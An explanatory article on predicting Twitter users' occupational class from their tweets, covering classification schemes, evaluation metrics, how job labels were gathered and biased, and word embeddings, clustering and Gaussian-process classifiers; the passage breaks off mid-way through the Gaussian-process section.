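# Inferring occupation from tweets: the classical classifiers and the language models judged against them

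## What does it mean to predict a person's job from tweets?

Occupation inference means working out what kind of work people do from what they post online. On Twitter (now X), a program takes one user's posts and assigns that user to one occupational class. An occupational class is a group of jobs in an official classification, such as "skilled trades occupations", rather than a single job title. The task is a form of attribute inference, which means working out personal traits that authors have not stated, such as age, income or politics, from their writing.

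Researchers began training programs to do this around 2010. The programs of that period are classical classifiers, models that learn from users whose trait is already known, after researchers have turned each user's text into a fixed list of numbers. A large language model such as GPT or Gemini takes the posts themselves and answers in words, usually without any training on the task. In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics*, Davoudi, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on the occupations of Twitter users and compared the results with four baselines, older methods that a newer one should beat. One baseline was BART, a pretrained language model from 2019, to which they gave a few labelled examples. The other three were methods from the classical period. The first, from *An analysis of the user occupational class through Twitter content*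 by Preoţiuc-Pietro, Lampos and Aletras (2015), combines word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words) with a probabilistic model called a Gaussian process. The second, which Davoudi and colleagues credit to Michelson and Macskassy (2010), matches the names in a user's tweets to entries in a knowledge base, a structured store of people, places and things. The third, which they trace to Pennacchiotti and Popescu (2011), feeds word weights called TF-IDF into gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

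### Why researchers wanted such predictions

Researchers tried to predict people's occupations before social media existed. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite a 1959 study in which the psychologist Wendell French compared measurements of 232 undergraduates with their future occupations. French concluded that skill with mathematical and verbal symbols, family finances, personality and body build helped predict a person's job.

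Sociolinguists such as Basil Bernstein and William Labov had long argued that social status influences how people use language, and Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues wanted to use tweets to test the idea on a large scale. They expected executives to write more about business and finance, people in manufacturing to write more about their own interests than about work, and sales staff to be chattier and less formal. A classifier is a reasonable test of this because, if what people post were unrelated to their jobs, it could do no better than guessing the most common class every time.

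Survey researchers had a more practical reason. Questionnaires reach few people, and respondents tend to give socially acceptable answers, while an economic census is costly and soon out of date. *Computational Socioeconomics* (Gao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) describes how researchers can instead question a small sample, train a model to link the answers to data already available for everybody, and use it to estimate the answers for the rest. The paper's example is estimating household income from mobile phone records, but the same reasoning applies to predicting jobs from tweets. The method depends on the sample resembling everyone else.

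Predicting occupation also has commercial uses. Advertisers and recommendation systems can use a person's occupation to choose what to show, and recruiters can use it to find candidates. Tuna, Akbas and colleagues (2016) add in *User Characterization for Online Social Networks* that the police may want to know more about a suspect behind an anonymous account.

Predicting a person's job from tweets is also a privacy problem, because people who leave their profession off a profile may not want it known. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) treats such inference as an attack to defend against, and Davoudi and colleagues warn of "privacy-sensitive profiling" in their conclusion.

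### The list of possible answers

A classifier can only choose from a predefined list of occupations. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues took theirs from the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) maintains. The 2010 edition has four nested levels: 9 major groups, 25 sub-major groups, 90 minor groups and 369 unit groups. Each level down adds a digit to a group's code.

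| Code | Major group | Usual preparation | Example jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Managers, directors and senior officials | Much knowledge and experience of how organisations run | Chief executive, bank manager |
| 2 | Professional occupations | Degree or equivalent | Mechanical engineer, nurse |
| 3 | Associate professional and technical occupations | High-level vocational qualification | System administrator, dispensing optician |
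| 4 | Administrative and secretarial occupations | Good general education | Legal clerk, company secretary |
| 5 | Skilled trades occupations | Long training, often at work | Electrical fitter, tailor |
| 6 | Caring, leisure and other service occupations | Good general education | Nursery assistant, hairdresser |
| 7 | Sales and customer service occupations | General education and sales training | Sales assistant, telephonist |
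| 8 | Process, plant and machine operatives | Experience with vehicles or machinery | Factory worker, van driver |
| 9 | Elementary occupations | Compulsory schooling | Shelf stacker, bartender |

ONS classifies jobs, defining a job as "a set of tasks or duties to be carried out by one person". It sorts them by skill level, roughly the time a person needs to become competent, and by skill specialisation, the field of knowledge involved. The broadest groups are based mainly on skill level, which makes them hard for a program to predict from words alone. Group 2 contains chemists, solicitors, clergy and software developers, whose tweets may have little vocabulary in common. People who work side by side can also be classified far apart. In the *Standard Occupational Classification* code list published by HESA, the British higher education statistics agency, a nurse falls under professional occupations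 (2), then health professionals (22), then nursing and midwifery professionals (223). A nursing auxiliary on the same ward falls under caring occupations, in group 6.

The correct label for the same tweets can also change when the occupational classification is revised. In the 2010 revision, ONS moved nurses from group 3 (associate professionals) up to group 2.

The American classification has the same name as the British one but different groups. According to the US government's catalogue entry *Standard Occupational Classification*, the 2018 edition has 23 major groups, 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed ones, and it classifies occupations mainly by similarity of duties. Davoudi and colleagues used this scheme at two levels, one with 18 groups and a finer one with 38. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with those of the 2015 study, which used the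 British classification.

### From a nurse's tweets to a prediction

A hypothetical hospital nurse tweets most days but never names the job. Some posts mention night shifts, a short-staffed ward, or a patient who finally went home, but many more are about a football club and a dog. A human reader would soon suspect a hospital job, while a classical classifier has to calculate that prediction from the tweets.

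The usual method is supervised classification. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, define it as taking an input $x$ and a fixed set of classes $Y = \{y_1, \dots, y_M\}$ and returning one predicted class $y \in Y$. The program learns to do this from a training set, $(d_1, c_1), \dots, (d_N, c_N)$, that pairs each of $N$ documents $d$ with its correct class $c$. For occupations, a document is everything collected from one user, and if the classes are the British major groups, $M$ is 9.

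So the work starts with collecting posts. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues gathered up to 3,200 of each user's latest tweets, for 5,191 users.

A feature is a number that describes a user, and every user gets the same list of features in the same order. The simplest features are word counts. Jurafsky and Martin call this representation a bag of words, because it records how often each word occurs but ignores their order. Suppose the nurse's posts contain 10,000 words, of which 150 concern health and 400 concern football. Dividing by the total gives 0.015 and 0.04, which allows a fair comparison with users who post far more or less. Other features don't depend on vocabulary, such as the number of followers or the share of tweets that contain links.

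Reducing tweets to a list of features loses a good deal of information. A patient in long treatment may use as many health words as a nurse does, and without the sentences, a patient's complaint about a ward looks much the same as a nurse's. No single feature is enough to identify a person's job, so the classifier relies on the whole list and on how such lists have tended to correspond to jobs among other people.

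Training supplies that last part. The program receives the features of thousands of users along with their ground truth, the labels that the researchers treat as correct, and adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match those labels reasonably well. If the pattern is present among the training users, the program can learn that "ward" plus "night shift" means group 2 without anyone writing that rule. It probably won't learn this if hardly any of those users are nurses.

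The last stage is a test on users who played no part in training. A program that stored every training user's label would score perfectly on those users but be useless for anyone new. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used 80% of their users for training, 10% for validation, to choose settings for two of the three kinds of model they compared, and the remaining 10%, about 520 people, for the test. If the nurse is one of those 520, the program gets the nurse's features without the label and gives each class a score, perhaps 0.48 for professional occupations (group 2), 0.31 for caring occupations (group 6) and small amounts for the rest. It outputs the class with the highest score, group 2, and the researchers mark it correct. They would have marked group 6 as wrong, just as they would a guess of "van driver".

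### Keeping score

The simplest measure is accuracy, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of test users. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much larger than the others. In an extreme example from University of Washington course slides, 99% of email is not spam, so a filter that always answers "not spam" is about 99% accurate but catches no spam. Researchers therefore report a majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

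Other measures look at each class separately. scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*, part of the manual for a widely used machine-learning library, defines them from counts of hits and misses. For the class "professional", true positives ($tp$) are professionals whom the program labels professional, false positives ($fp$) are other people to whom it gives that label, and false negatives ($fn$) are professionals it misses. Then

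$$\text{precision} = \frac{tp}{tp + fp}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{tp}{tp + fn}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Precision is the share of people given a label who actually belong to that class. Recall is the share of people in the class whom the program finds. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, weighting each class by its share of the test users.

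Suppose a test set holds 100 people: 70 professionals, 20 skilled tradespeople and 10 sales workers. Program A ignores the tweets and answers "professional" every time, so its accuracy is 70%. Program B uses the tweets and gets these results.

| Class | People in class | Times B gives this label | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 70 | 59 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
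| Skilled trades | 20 | 25 | 12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Sales | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

B gets 50 + 12 + 6 = 68 people right, so it is less accurate than A, which has learned nothing and labels everyone a professional. But B has a higher weighted F1. For professionals, A has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Its F1 for the other two classes is 0, so its weighted F1 is 0.7 × 0.82, or about 0.58. B's is 0.7 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.1 × 0.46, or about 0.70.

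Even so, 0.58 is generous to A, because weighted F1 still favours the big classes and a program can do badly on the small ones without losing much. Macro F1 counts every class equally, and would give A 0.27 and B 0.59. According to scikit-learn's manual, macro averaging can instead over-emphasise poor results on rare classes.

In their main 2015 result, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' best model reached 52.7% accuracy over the nine major groups. Professionals made up about a third of their users, so the right comparison is the majority baseline of 34.4%, not the 11% expected from random guessing. The model correctly placed roughly 95 more people out of 520 than that baseline. On the 55 minor groups in their data, accuracy fell to 29.2%, but the majority baseline was only 3.4%, so this result is arguably more impressive.

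## How did researchers learn users' real jobs, and whom did that leave out?

To check a prediction, researchers need to know the user's real job, but Twitter profiles have no field for occupation. Most job labels in this research come from the bio, a public description of up to 160 characters in which users write what they like. Classifiers therefore learn from people who chose to state their job, and researchers usually test them on others who did the same.

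### Building the 5,191-user data set

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues first checked how often bios mention a job. They read the bios of 500 random users who had at least 200 tweets, mostly in English. Only 20% contained job-related information. Another 45.8% described the user in some other way, 22% held unrelated text and 12.2% were empty. A data set built from bios would therefore have left out about four in five of these users.

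To find the others, the team took the specific job titles that the British SOC lists under its unit groups and asked Twitter's search service for up to 200 accounts whose bios best matched each title. They pooled the accounts by minor group, one level up, and went through them by hand, removing companies, accounts with empty bios, and people whose bios did not show that they held the job. This removed about half of the accounts. They also dropped anyone who fell into more than one group or had tweeted fewer than 50 times, and then every minor group with fewer than 45 users left. That left 5,191 users in 55 of the 90 minor groups. The team collected these users' 10,796,836 tweets around 5 August 2014.

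Professionals make up 34.5% of these users, associate professionals 20.6%, skilled trades 16.7% and managers 9.7%. The other five major groups make up the remaining 18.5%. Only 1.4%, or about 73 people, are in sales and customer service. A 10% test set would contain about seven of them, so one lucky guess would raise recall for the class by about 14 percentage points.

These shares reflect how the sample was built, so they don't estimate who uses Twitter. Each job title could contribute at most 200 accounts, so a class could grow large by having many titles that people put in their bios, even if few people held each one. The minimum of 45 users made jobs that people rarely announce more likely to be left out. Cleaners (47 users), security guards and similar workers (46) and the textile and garment trades (45) barely met it, while functional managers and directors, the largest minor group,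 had 184.

The team did not give the classifier the users' bios. They had picked every user because of a job title in the bio, so a classifier that could read the bio would only have had to find that title, and its score would not have measured how well tweets predict occupation. They added that excluding bios lost little information, since fewer than 20% of bios bear directly on the user's occupation. But that figure seems to come from the random sample, whereas all 5,191 chosen users had a job in their bio. The paper also describes no step that removed job titles from the tweets, so a physiotherapist who tweets "as a physio" still reveals their job to the classifier.

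Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues acknowledged that users had selected themselves. They pointed out that other researchers commonly filter by self-disclosure too, but that doesn't reduce the bias.

### Letting a program read the bios

Because reading thousands of bios by hand is slow, Sloan, Morgan and colleagues (2015) tried to automate it for British users in *Who Tweets?*. Their program compares each bio with the official list of 28,019 job titles, then uses tables from the Office for National Statistics to convert the job into a social class. The classes come from the government's standard scheme, NS-SEC, and run from 1 (higher managerial and professional) to 7 (routine jobs). An eighth class covers people who have never worked or have long been unemployed, but the program never assigns it.

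Two rules settle most conflicts. If a bio names several jobs, the program takes the first, and it matches the longest title it can, so a "landscape gardener" is not recorded as just a "gardener". The paper's invented example is a lecturer in social science who is also an "amateur horror writer and keen fair-weather gardener". The three jobs belong to different classes, and the program correctly picks lecturer, but it would pick wrongly if a hobby came first.

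Many errors came from the list of job titles, which has built up over a long time. A "devil" was once a printer's apprentice, but in a bio the word more likely refers to a sports team such as the Cardiff Devils. Other words mistaken for jobs were "doctor" in "Doctor Who fan", "father" in "father of two", and the surname Smith. The researchers wrote exceptions for such cases as they found them.

The program assigned an occupation to 32,032 users. Three of the authors then checked the same random 1,000. All three rejected 241 of the assignments, and at least one rejected 422, so the error rate is between 24% and 42%, depending on whether all three had to reject an assignment or only one. The most frequent mistakes were "member", "head" and "supporter". All three checkers rejected 8.0% of assignments in class 2, but 47.2% in class 6 (semi-routine jobs) and 49.2% in class 7. They also rejected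 32.2% in class 1, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the program is effective for that class.

The checkers could tell only whether the program had understood the bio, and nobody checked whether the user really did the job. Even an undisputed label could therefore be wrong, since a keen amateur might write "photographer" in a bio just as a professional would.

Sloan and colleagues compared the resulting classes with the 2011 census. Class 1 made up 15.2% of both Twitter users and the British population. Class 2, which includes actors, artists and dancers, was about twice as common on Twitter as in the census. Some of those users may have been listing hobbies, and people in creative work may use Twitter to promote themselves. Electricians, plumbers and others in class 5 were less common on Twitter than in the census.

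Classes 6 and 7 looked about the right size in the program's raw output, but largely because of its mistakes. The most frequent "occupations" in class 7 were "owner", "page" and "former". Both classes shrank considerably once the researchers kept only assignments that all three checkers accepted. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues cite this work as showing that a data set built from bios can match the real distribution of British occupations, a more favorable reading than these results support.

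In a face-to-face survey by the polling company Ipsos MORI, 33% of British Twitter users were in the two highest social grades, while 55.7% of users in Sloan and colleagues' full data were in classes 1 and 2. The two schemes are not identical, but a gap that wide suggests that people with high-status jobs mention them more often, or that some users inflate what they do. Young people may also be more willing to state their age. Of the 1,470 users whose age the program could find, 93.9% were 35 or younger, whereas the survey found that nearly two thirds of users were under 35.

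The share of users whose bios name a job also varies with how researchers find the accounts. Kim, Wan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Data Collection Methods in Twitter*, collected Australian users in four ways and matched their bios against the Australian list of occupations. Bios matched for 24.5% of people who had posted about news and events that librarians in New South Wales were tracking, but for only 12.0% of accounts found by following social connections, a method that also picks up people who rarely post. Frequent posters may therefore be more likely to name a job, though the two groups could differ in other ways.

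Kim and colleagues then ranked the eight major Australian occupation groups by size and compared the order with the 2011 census. All four collection methods scored 0.57 on Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. A score of 0.57 means that 22 of the 28 pairs of groups were in the right order. Professionals ranked first and managers fourth under every method, as in the census, but no method put the other six groups in the right order. The result was just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

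Researchers were still matching job titles in bios in 2023. Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, considered classifiers trained on the 5,191-user data but judged their accuracy of about 50% unsatisfactory, so they searched the bios for 30 common occupations instead. Koonchanok, Pan and Jang (2023), in *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter*, found an occupation for 60.4% of 314,645 tweets. This figure is hard to compare with the 20% from 2015 because they counted tweets rather than users, looked only at people discussing ChatGPT, and accepted entries such as "student", "founder" and "tech".

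### Labels from outside the bio

Public directories were an early alternative. On WeFollow, users registered themselves under headings such as a political party, which gave researchers thousands of free labels. *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter* (Cohen and Ruths, 2013) found that most people on lists of self-declared Republicans and Democrats were politicians. Nearly all the party supporters in such directories also displayed their allegiance prominently in their profiles. Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, has a similar bias towards visible people, because it records occupations only for those notable enough to have an entry.

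LinkedIn has more ordinary workers. In *Location, Occupation, and Semantics based Socioeconomic Status Inference on Twitter*, Levy Abitbol, Karsai and Fleury (2019) obtained job titles for 4,140 French Twitter users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They trust these titles more than Twitter bios because people who know the user professionally can check a LinkedIn profile. But people who link the two accounts probably use Twitter at least partly for work, and the sample leaves out anyone who has no LinkedIn page or wants to keep the accounts separate.

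The same researchers also tried to avoid self-description entirely. They inferred home locations for 32,053 of 1.3 million users from where those users had tweeted, and assigned each the median income of the surrounding census block. This method gives the same income to all users in a block of about 2,000 inhabitants and does not identify their occupations. Few tweets include exact coordinates; *A Method for Estimating Individual Socioeconomic Status of Twitter Users* (2022) puts the share at 1 to 2%.

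Paid annotators can label people who haven't disclosed their jobs, by reading their profiles or tweets and guessing. Culotta, Ravi and Cutler (2016), in *Predicting Twitter User Demographics using Distant Supervision from Website Traffic Data*, object that this is expensive and error-prone, and that income and education are hard to see in a profile. The method is also circular, because if annotators assume that someone who writes about football and vans is a manual worker, a classifier that learns the same stereotype will score well.

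Culotta and colleagues used audience statistics for websites instead. They assumed that if half of a site's visitors have a degree, about half of its Twitter followers do too, and they trained a model on such group averages. Individual users don't have to disclose anything, but the approach depends on a site's followers resembling its visitors. The audience statistics also covered traits such as age, income and education rather than occupation.

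Asking people directly is the most trustworthy method, but it costs the most per person and covers only those who agree to take part and share their Twitter username.

### Do people who announce a trait write about it more?

Leaving out users who don't state their job would hardly matter if they tweeted like colleagues who do. The clearest test of this kind of assumption concerns politics. Cohen and Ruths assembled three groups of American users. One consisted of governors, senators and members of the House of Representatives, and another of people who named a party or political leaning in their profile.

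The researchers built the third group from 10,000 random users who mentioned no party in their profile. They selected people who had used hashtags popular with politicians of both parties, and avoided hashtags that one side favoured because those would have filled the group with people who were easy to classify. Five paid workers read up to ten political tweets from each user and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. The researchers kept a user only if at least three workers agreed on a party, which left roughly 3% of the original 10,000.

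Within each group, the researchers trained and tested a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two classes.

| Group | Users | Always guessing the larger party | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 397 | 51% | 91% |
| Declared partisans | 1,837 | 53% | 84% |
| Ordinary users who mention politics | 262 | 60% | 68% |

The paper stresses the fall in accuracy from 91% to 68% (its abstract rounds the last figure down to 65%). The drop in the classifier's advantage over guessing is more striking. It beat always naming the larger party by 40 percentage points for politicians, but by only eight for ordinary users. Even these ordinary users talked about politics on Twitter, which most users in the random sample did not.

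Vocabulary is part of the explanation. Topics overlapped by 37% between Republican and Democratic politicians but by 61% between ordinary users of the two parties, so the classifier had fewer differences to use with ordinary users. The small size of the third group may also have lowered accuracy, but it can't be the main cause, since 397 politicians were enough for 91% accuracy.

Cohen and Ruths also trained a classifier on each group and tested it on the others, with accuracy ranging from 54% to 72%. Their introduction gives an accuracy of only 11% for a classifier trained on politicians and tested on ordinary users, but no figure in their results table is close to that, and the table is more reliable.

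The experiment's labels for ordinary users were guesses, so if the workers guessed wrong, even a perfect classifier's correct answers would have been counted as errors. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by paying 3,938 Americans to complete a survey in which they placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. For comparison, the researchers also collected the accounts of 13,651 obvious partisans, who followed four leading politicians on one side and none of the four on the other.

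They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random liberal as more liberal than a random conservative. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. A classifier using word clusters scored 0.891 on the obvious partisans. On surveyed users it scored 0.785 for the two extremes of the scale, 0.662 for plain conservatives against liberals, and only 0.581 for moderate conservatives against moderate liberals. The obvious partisans also used political words more than three times as often as the most extreme people in the survey.

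A classifier trained on the obvious partisans did worse on survey respondents at the political extremes than one trained on the survey data (0.708 against 0.785), despite having over ten times as much training data. But when the researchers gave it only political terms as features, its score rose to 0.766, nearly closing the gap. A classifier trained on people who advertise a trait can apparently learn something that holds for others, if its features are closely related to that trait.

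Research on ethnicity also gives some support to self-disclosed labels. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, searched bios for phrases such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy" and trained classifiers on the people they found. They tested the classifiers on users who had stated their ethnicity in a survey. One test set had equal numbers from four groups, so guessing would score 25%. On that set, a word-count classifier trained on strangers' judgements scored 40.9%, one trained on filtered self-descriptions scored 47.3%, and one trained on both scored 50.9%.

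Relying on self-descriptions can also skew a sample by race. In the set that Wood-Doughty and colleagues built from two-word phrases, 40.8% of users were Black and 1.4% Hispanic, compared with 9.5% and 6.1% in the survey data. When tested on the survey users in their natural proportions, the classifier trained on filtered self-descriptions was right 72.4% of the time, while always answering "white" would have been right 80.8% of the time.

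Programs that read bios have a similar problem. The method in *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (2021) worked much worse on random Twitter users than on users whom researchers had matched to American voter records. The random sample contained more bios in other languages, and the matched users, who by definition used their real identity, seemed to use Twitter differently.

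Levy Abitbol and colleagues suspect that job classifiers have the same problem. They warn that features learned from the 5,191 users "might not be easily recovered from a wider sample of Twitter users". It is uncertain how much accuracy would fall. Politics may be an unusually bad case, since many declared partisans are on Twitter to argue for their side, whereas a plumber with "plumber" in the bio may tweet mainly about football. An illustrator or consultant who uses the account to find clients is more like the partisan. Accuracy would therefore probably fall by different amounts in different occupations, and most in those where people state their job to advertise.

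### Accounts that disappear

The 5,191-user data set has also been shrinking. The public release contains user numbers and word counts, which are enough to repeat the original analysis. Researchers who need anything else, such as a user's contacts, have to return to Twitter, where some accounts no longer exist or are private. Aletras and Chamberlain (2018), in *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information*, could collect contacts for 4,625 users and suggest that the rest had deleted their accounts or made them private. Pan, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Twitter Homophily*, obtained 4,557 and listed suspended accounts and protected tweets among the reasons for the missing users.

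The original paper gives only percentages for each class, so the 2015 counts below are approximate.

| Major group | 2015 | Aletras and Chamberlain | Pan and colleagues | Lost by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 504 | 461 | 461 | 8% |
| Professionals | 1,791 | 1,615 | 1,611 | 10% |
| Associate professionals | 1,069 | 950 | 926 | 13% |
| Administrative | 197 | 168 | 162 | 18% |
| Skilled trades | 867 | 782 | 768 | 11% |
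| Caring and leisure | 317 | 270 | 259 | 18% |
| Sales | 73 | 56 | 58 | 20% |
| Machine operatives | 218 | 192 | 188 | 14% |
| Elementary | 156 | 131 | 124 | 20% |
| All | 5,191 | 4,625 | 4,557 | 12% |

Overall, 12% of users were gone by 2019, but the loss was about 8% among managers and 20% among sales and elementary workers. The classes that were already small shrank fastest. The number of sales workers rose from 56 to 58 between the two studies, so some of the difference must come from how each team downloaded its data.

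Papers from different years therefore measured accuracy on slightly different sets of users, even when they cite the same data set. When Aletras and Chamberlain retrained the best 2015 method on their 4,625 users, it scored 49.6% instead of 52.7%. They also split the users into training and test sets differently, which could account for some of the drop.

Other collections have lost far more. In 2019, Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to download three older sets of users with ethnicity labels. In the two sets labelled by paid annotators, 60.0% and 36.5% of the users were missing, compared with 4.7% in the survey-based set.

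Language changes too, and a classifier trained on old tweets can lose accuracy on new ones. The 2015 study built its word groups from tweets posted in January and February 2011. One of its most informative groups, football, centres on the surnames of players from that time, such as Gallas, Heitinga and Pienaar. Football fans now tweet about other players, whose names may be missing from that vocabulary.

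## How do word embeddings and word clusters reveal a job?

A nurse who tweets about a "ward" and a pharmacist who tweets about "prescriptions" are both writing about health care, but a plain word count treats the two words as unrelated. Word embeddings and word clusters let a classifier treat them as related. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues built both from a large collection of tweets without job labels, then used them to represent each of their 5,191 labelled users as a short list of numbers.

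The large collection came from a 10% sample of Twitter traffic in January and February 2011. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues put it at 400 million tweets in their conference slides. They kept the 71,555 most frequent words as their vocabulary. A classifier with one feature per word would have had about 17 times as many features as training users. Many words would also have appeared in only a few users' tweets, where a match with a job could easily be a coincidence. Grouping related words reduced the number of features to between 30 and 200 and produced groups that the researchers could read and interpret.

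### Scoring pairs of words

Words with related meanings tend to appear in the same tweets. A raw count of shared tweets is a poor measure of this, because "the" appears alongside everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) instead compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of tweets that contain word $x$, and $P(x, y)$ is the share that contain both words. If the words are unrelated, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

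PMI scores are too high for rare words. *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives an example from a small table of Wikipedia word counts. "Cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and "strawberry" occurs near "sugar" only 19 times, yet the PMI of strawberry and sugar is higher (5.51 against 4.38, using base-2 logarithms).

Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used a normalised version that the linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed in 2009:

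$$\text{NPMI}(x, y) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(x, y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}}{-\log P(x, y)}$$

This score runs from −1 for words that never occur together, through 0 for unrelated words, to 1 for words that occur only together. The division holds back rare pairs, for which $-\log P(x, y)$ is large. Cherry and pie now score 0.93 and strawberry and sugar 0.59, so the pair with more evidence behind it comes out ahead. (The 2015 paper prints the formula with a multiplication where Bouma has a division. This is presumably a misprint, since multiplying would make the bias towards rare pairs worse.)

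### Two kinds of embedding

Scoring every pair of words produces a table with 71,555 rows and as many columns. Each row describes one word by its association with all the others. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of compressing a table, approximates this table $M$ as a product of three much smaller ones:

$$M \approx U_k \Sigma_k V_k^{\top}$$

The number $k$ sets how many underlying patterns to keep, and the team tried 30, 50, 100 and 200. Each word's embedding is a list of $k$ numbers. "Physio" and "physiotherapist" can get similar embeddings even if nobody uses both in one tweet, because both occur with words like "injury".

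The team's other embeddings came from the program word2vec. Its skip-gram version goes through the text one word at a time and trains a small neural network to predict the neighbouring words. Every word $w$ has two lists of numbers, $v_w$ for when it is the word in focus and $v'_w$ for when it is a neighbour. The network estimates the probability that $c$ is a real neighbour of $w$ as $\sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

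Comparing each real neighbour with the whole vocabulary would take too long, so the program compares it with a few words that it picks at random. This shortcut is called negative sampling. For each real pair, with a set $N$ of random words, training tries to maximise

$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{n \in N} \log \sigma(-v'_n \cdot v_w)$$

Suppose the nurse writes "long shift on the ward". The program might pair "shift" with its real neighbour "ward" and with the random word "marzipan". Aletras and Chamberlain, who applied the same procedure to Twitter accounts instead of words, write out the adjustment that follows:

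$$v_w \leftarrow v_w - \eta \sum_{j} \left(\sigma(v'_j \cdot v_w) - t_j\right) v'_j$$

The target $t_j$ is 1 for the real neighbour and 0 for a random word, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The adjustment moves "shift" towards "ward" and away from "marzipan". If the network's prediction is already close to the target, the bracket is close to zero and the adjustment is tiny. After millions of these steps, words with similar neighbours have similar embeddings.

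The two methods are similar, since Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that skip-gram with negative sampling also, in effect, compresses a table of PMI scores. One difference is that skip-gram uses only pairs of words that appear close together, while the team's NPMI table counts any two words in the same tweet. The team trained word2vec with 50 numbers per word and tried no other size.

### Sorting the vocabulary into topics

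The individual numbers in an embedding have no obvious meaning, so nobody can tell from a user's embedding what the user writes about. The team therefore also sorted the vocabulary into word clusters, which they treated as topics.

They started from a similarity score for every pair of words. For the word2vec embeddings this was the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

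$$\cos(v_x, v_y) = \frac{v_x \cdot v_y}{\lVert v_x \rVert \, \lVert v_y \rVert}$$

For the other set of clusters, they used the NPMI scores directly. Spectral clustering then treats the words as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar words, and tries to split the network by cutting mostly weak links. Checking every possible cut would take too long, so in its simplest form the method computes a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$, where $W$ holds the similarities and $D$ holds each word's total similarity on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues assign nearly equal values to strongly linked words. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then use those values as coordinates and group the words that lie close together.

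The researchers have to choose the number of clusters beforehand. The team took 30, 50, 100 and 200 from their own earlier work on how influential Twitter users are. With 200 clusters, a cluster has about 360 words on average. To see what each one was about, they listed its most frequent words and its most central words. The centrality of a word $w$ in cluster $c$ is its average NPMI with the cluster's other words:

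$$C_w = \frac{\sum_{x \in c} \text{NPMI}(w, x)}{|c| - 1}$$

In one cluster, which the team labelled Health, the central words include "chemotherapy", "diagnosis" and "arthritis", and the frequent ones include "cancer", "stress" and "patients". The team wrote the cluster labels by hand, and the classifier did not use them.

Every word belongs to exactly one cluster, even if it has several meanings. The most frequent words in the Football cluster include "van", "foster" and "cole", presumably because they are parts of players' names. When a van driver tweets about the van, the word is therefore counted under Football.

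Once the clusters exist, the program counts how many of a user's words fall into each cluster and converts the counts to shares. The nurse's share of health words is one of 200 shares that together make up the nurse's distribution over topics.

### Comparing users with a Gaussian process

The team compared three kinds of classifier for predicting jobs from topics. They preferred a Gaussian process, which predicts a new user's job from that user's similarity to the training users. Lampos (2016), a member of the team, gives three reasons for the choice in his lecture slides, *Mining socio-political and socio-economic signals from social media content*: it can model curved relationships, it performs well, and it shows which features matter.

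A formula called a kernel measures the similarity. The team used the squared exponential kernel:

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{2 l_i^2}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are two users' scores on topic $i$, $d$ is the number of topics, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, two users with identical scores have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as their scores move apart. The lengthscale $l_i$ controls how fast it falls for topic $i$. If $l_i$ is short, even a small difference on that topic makes two users dissimilar.

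For example, take two users who match on every topic except Arts, where they are one unit apart. Arts has an average lengthscale of 1.35, so their similarity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1^2}{2 \times 1.35^2}\right) \approx 0.76$$

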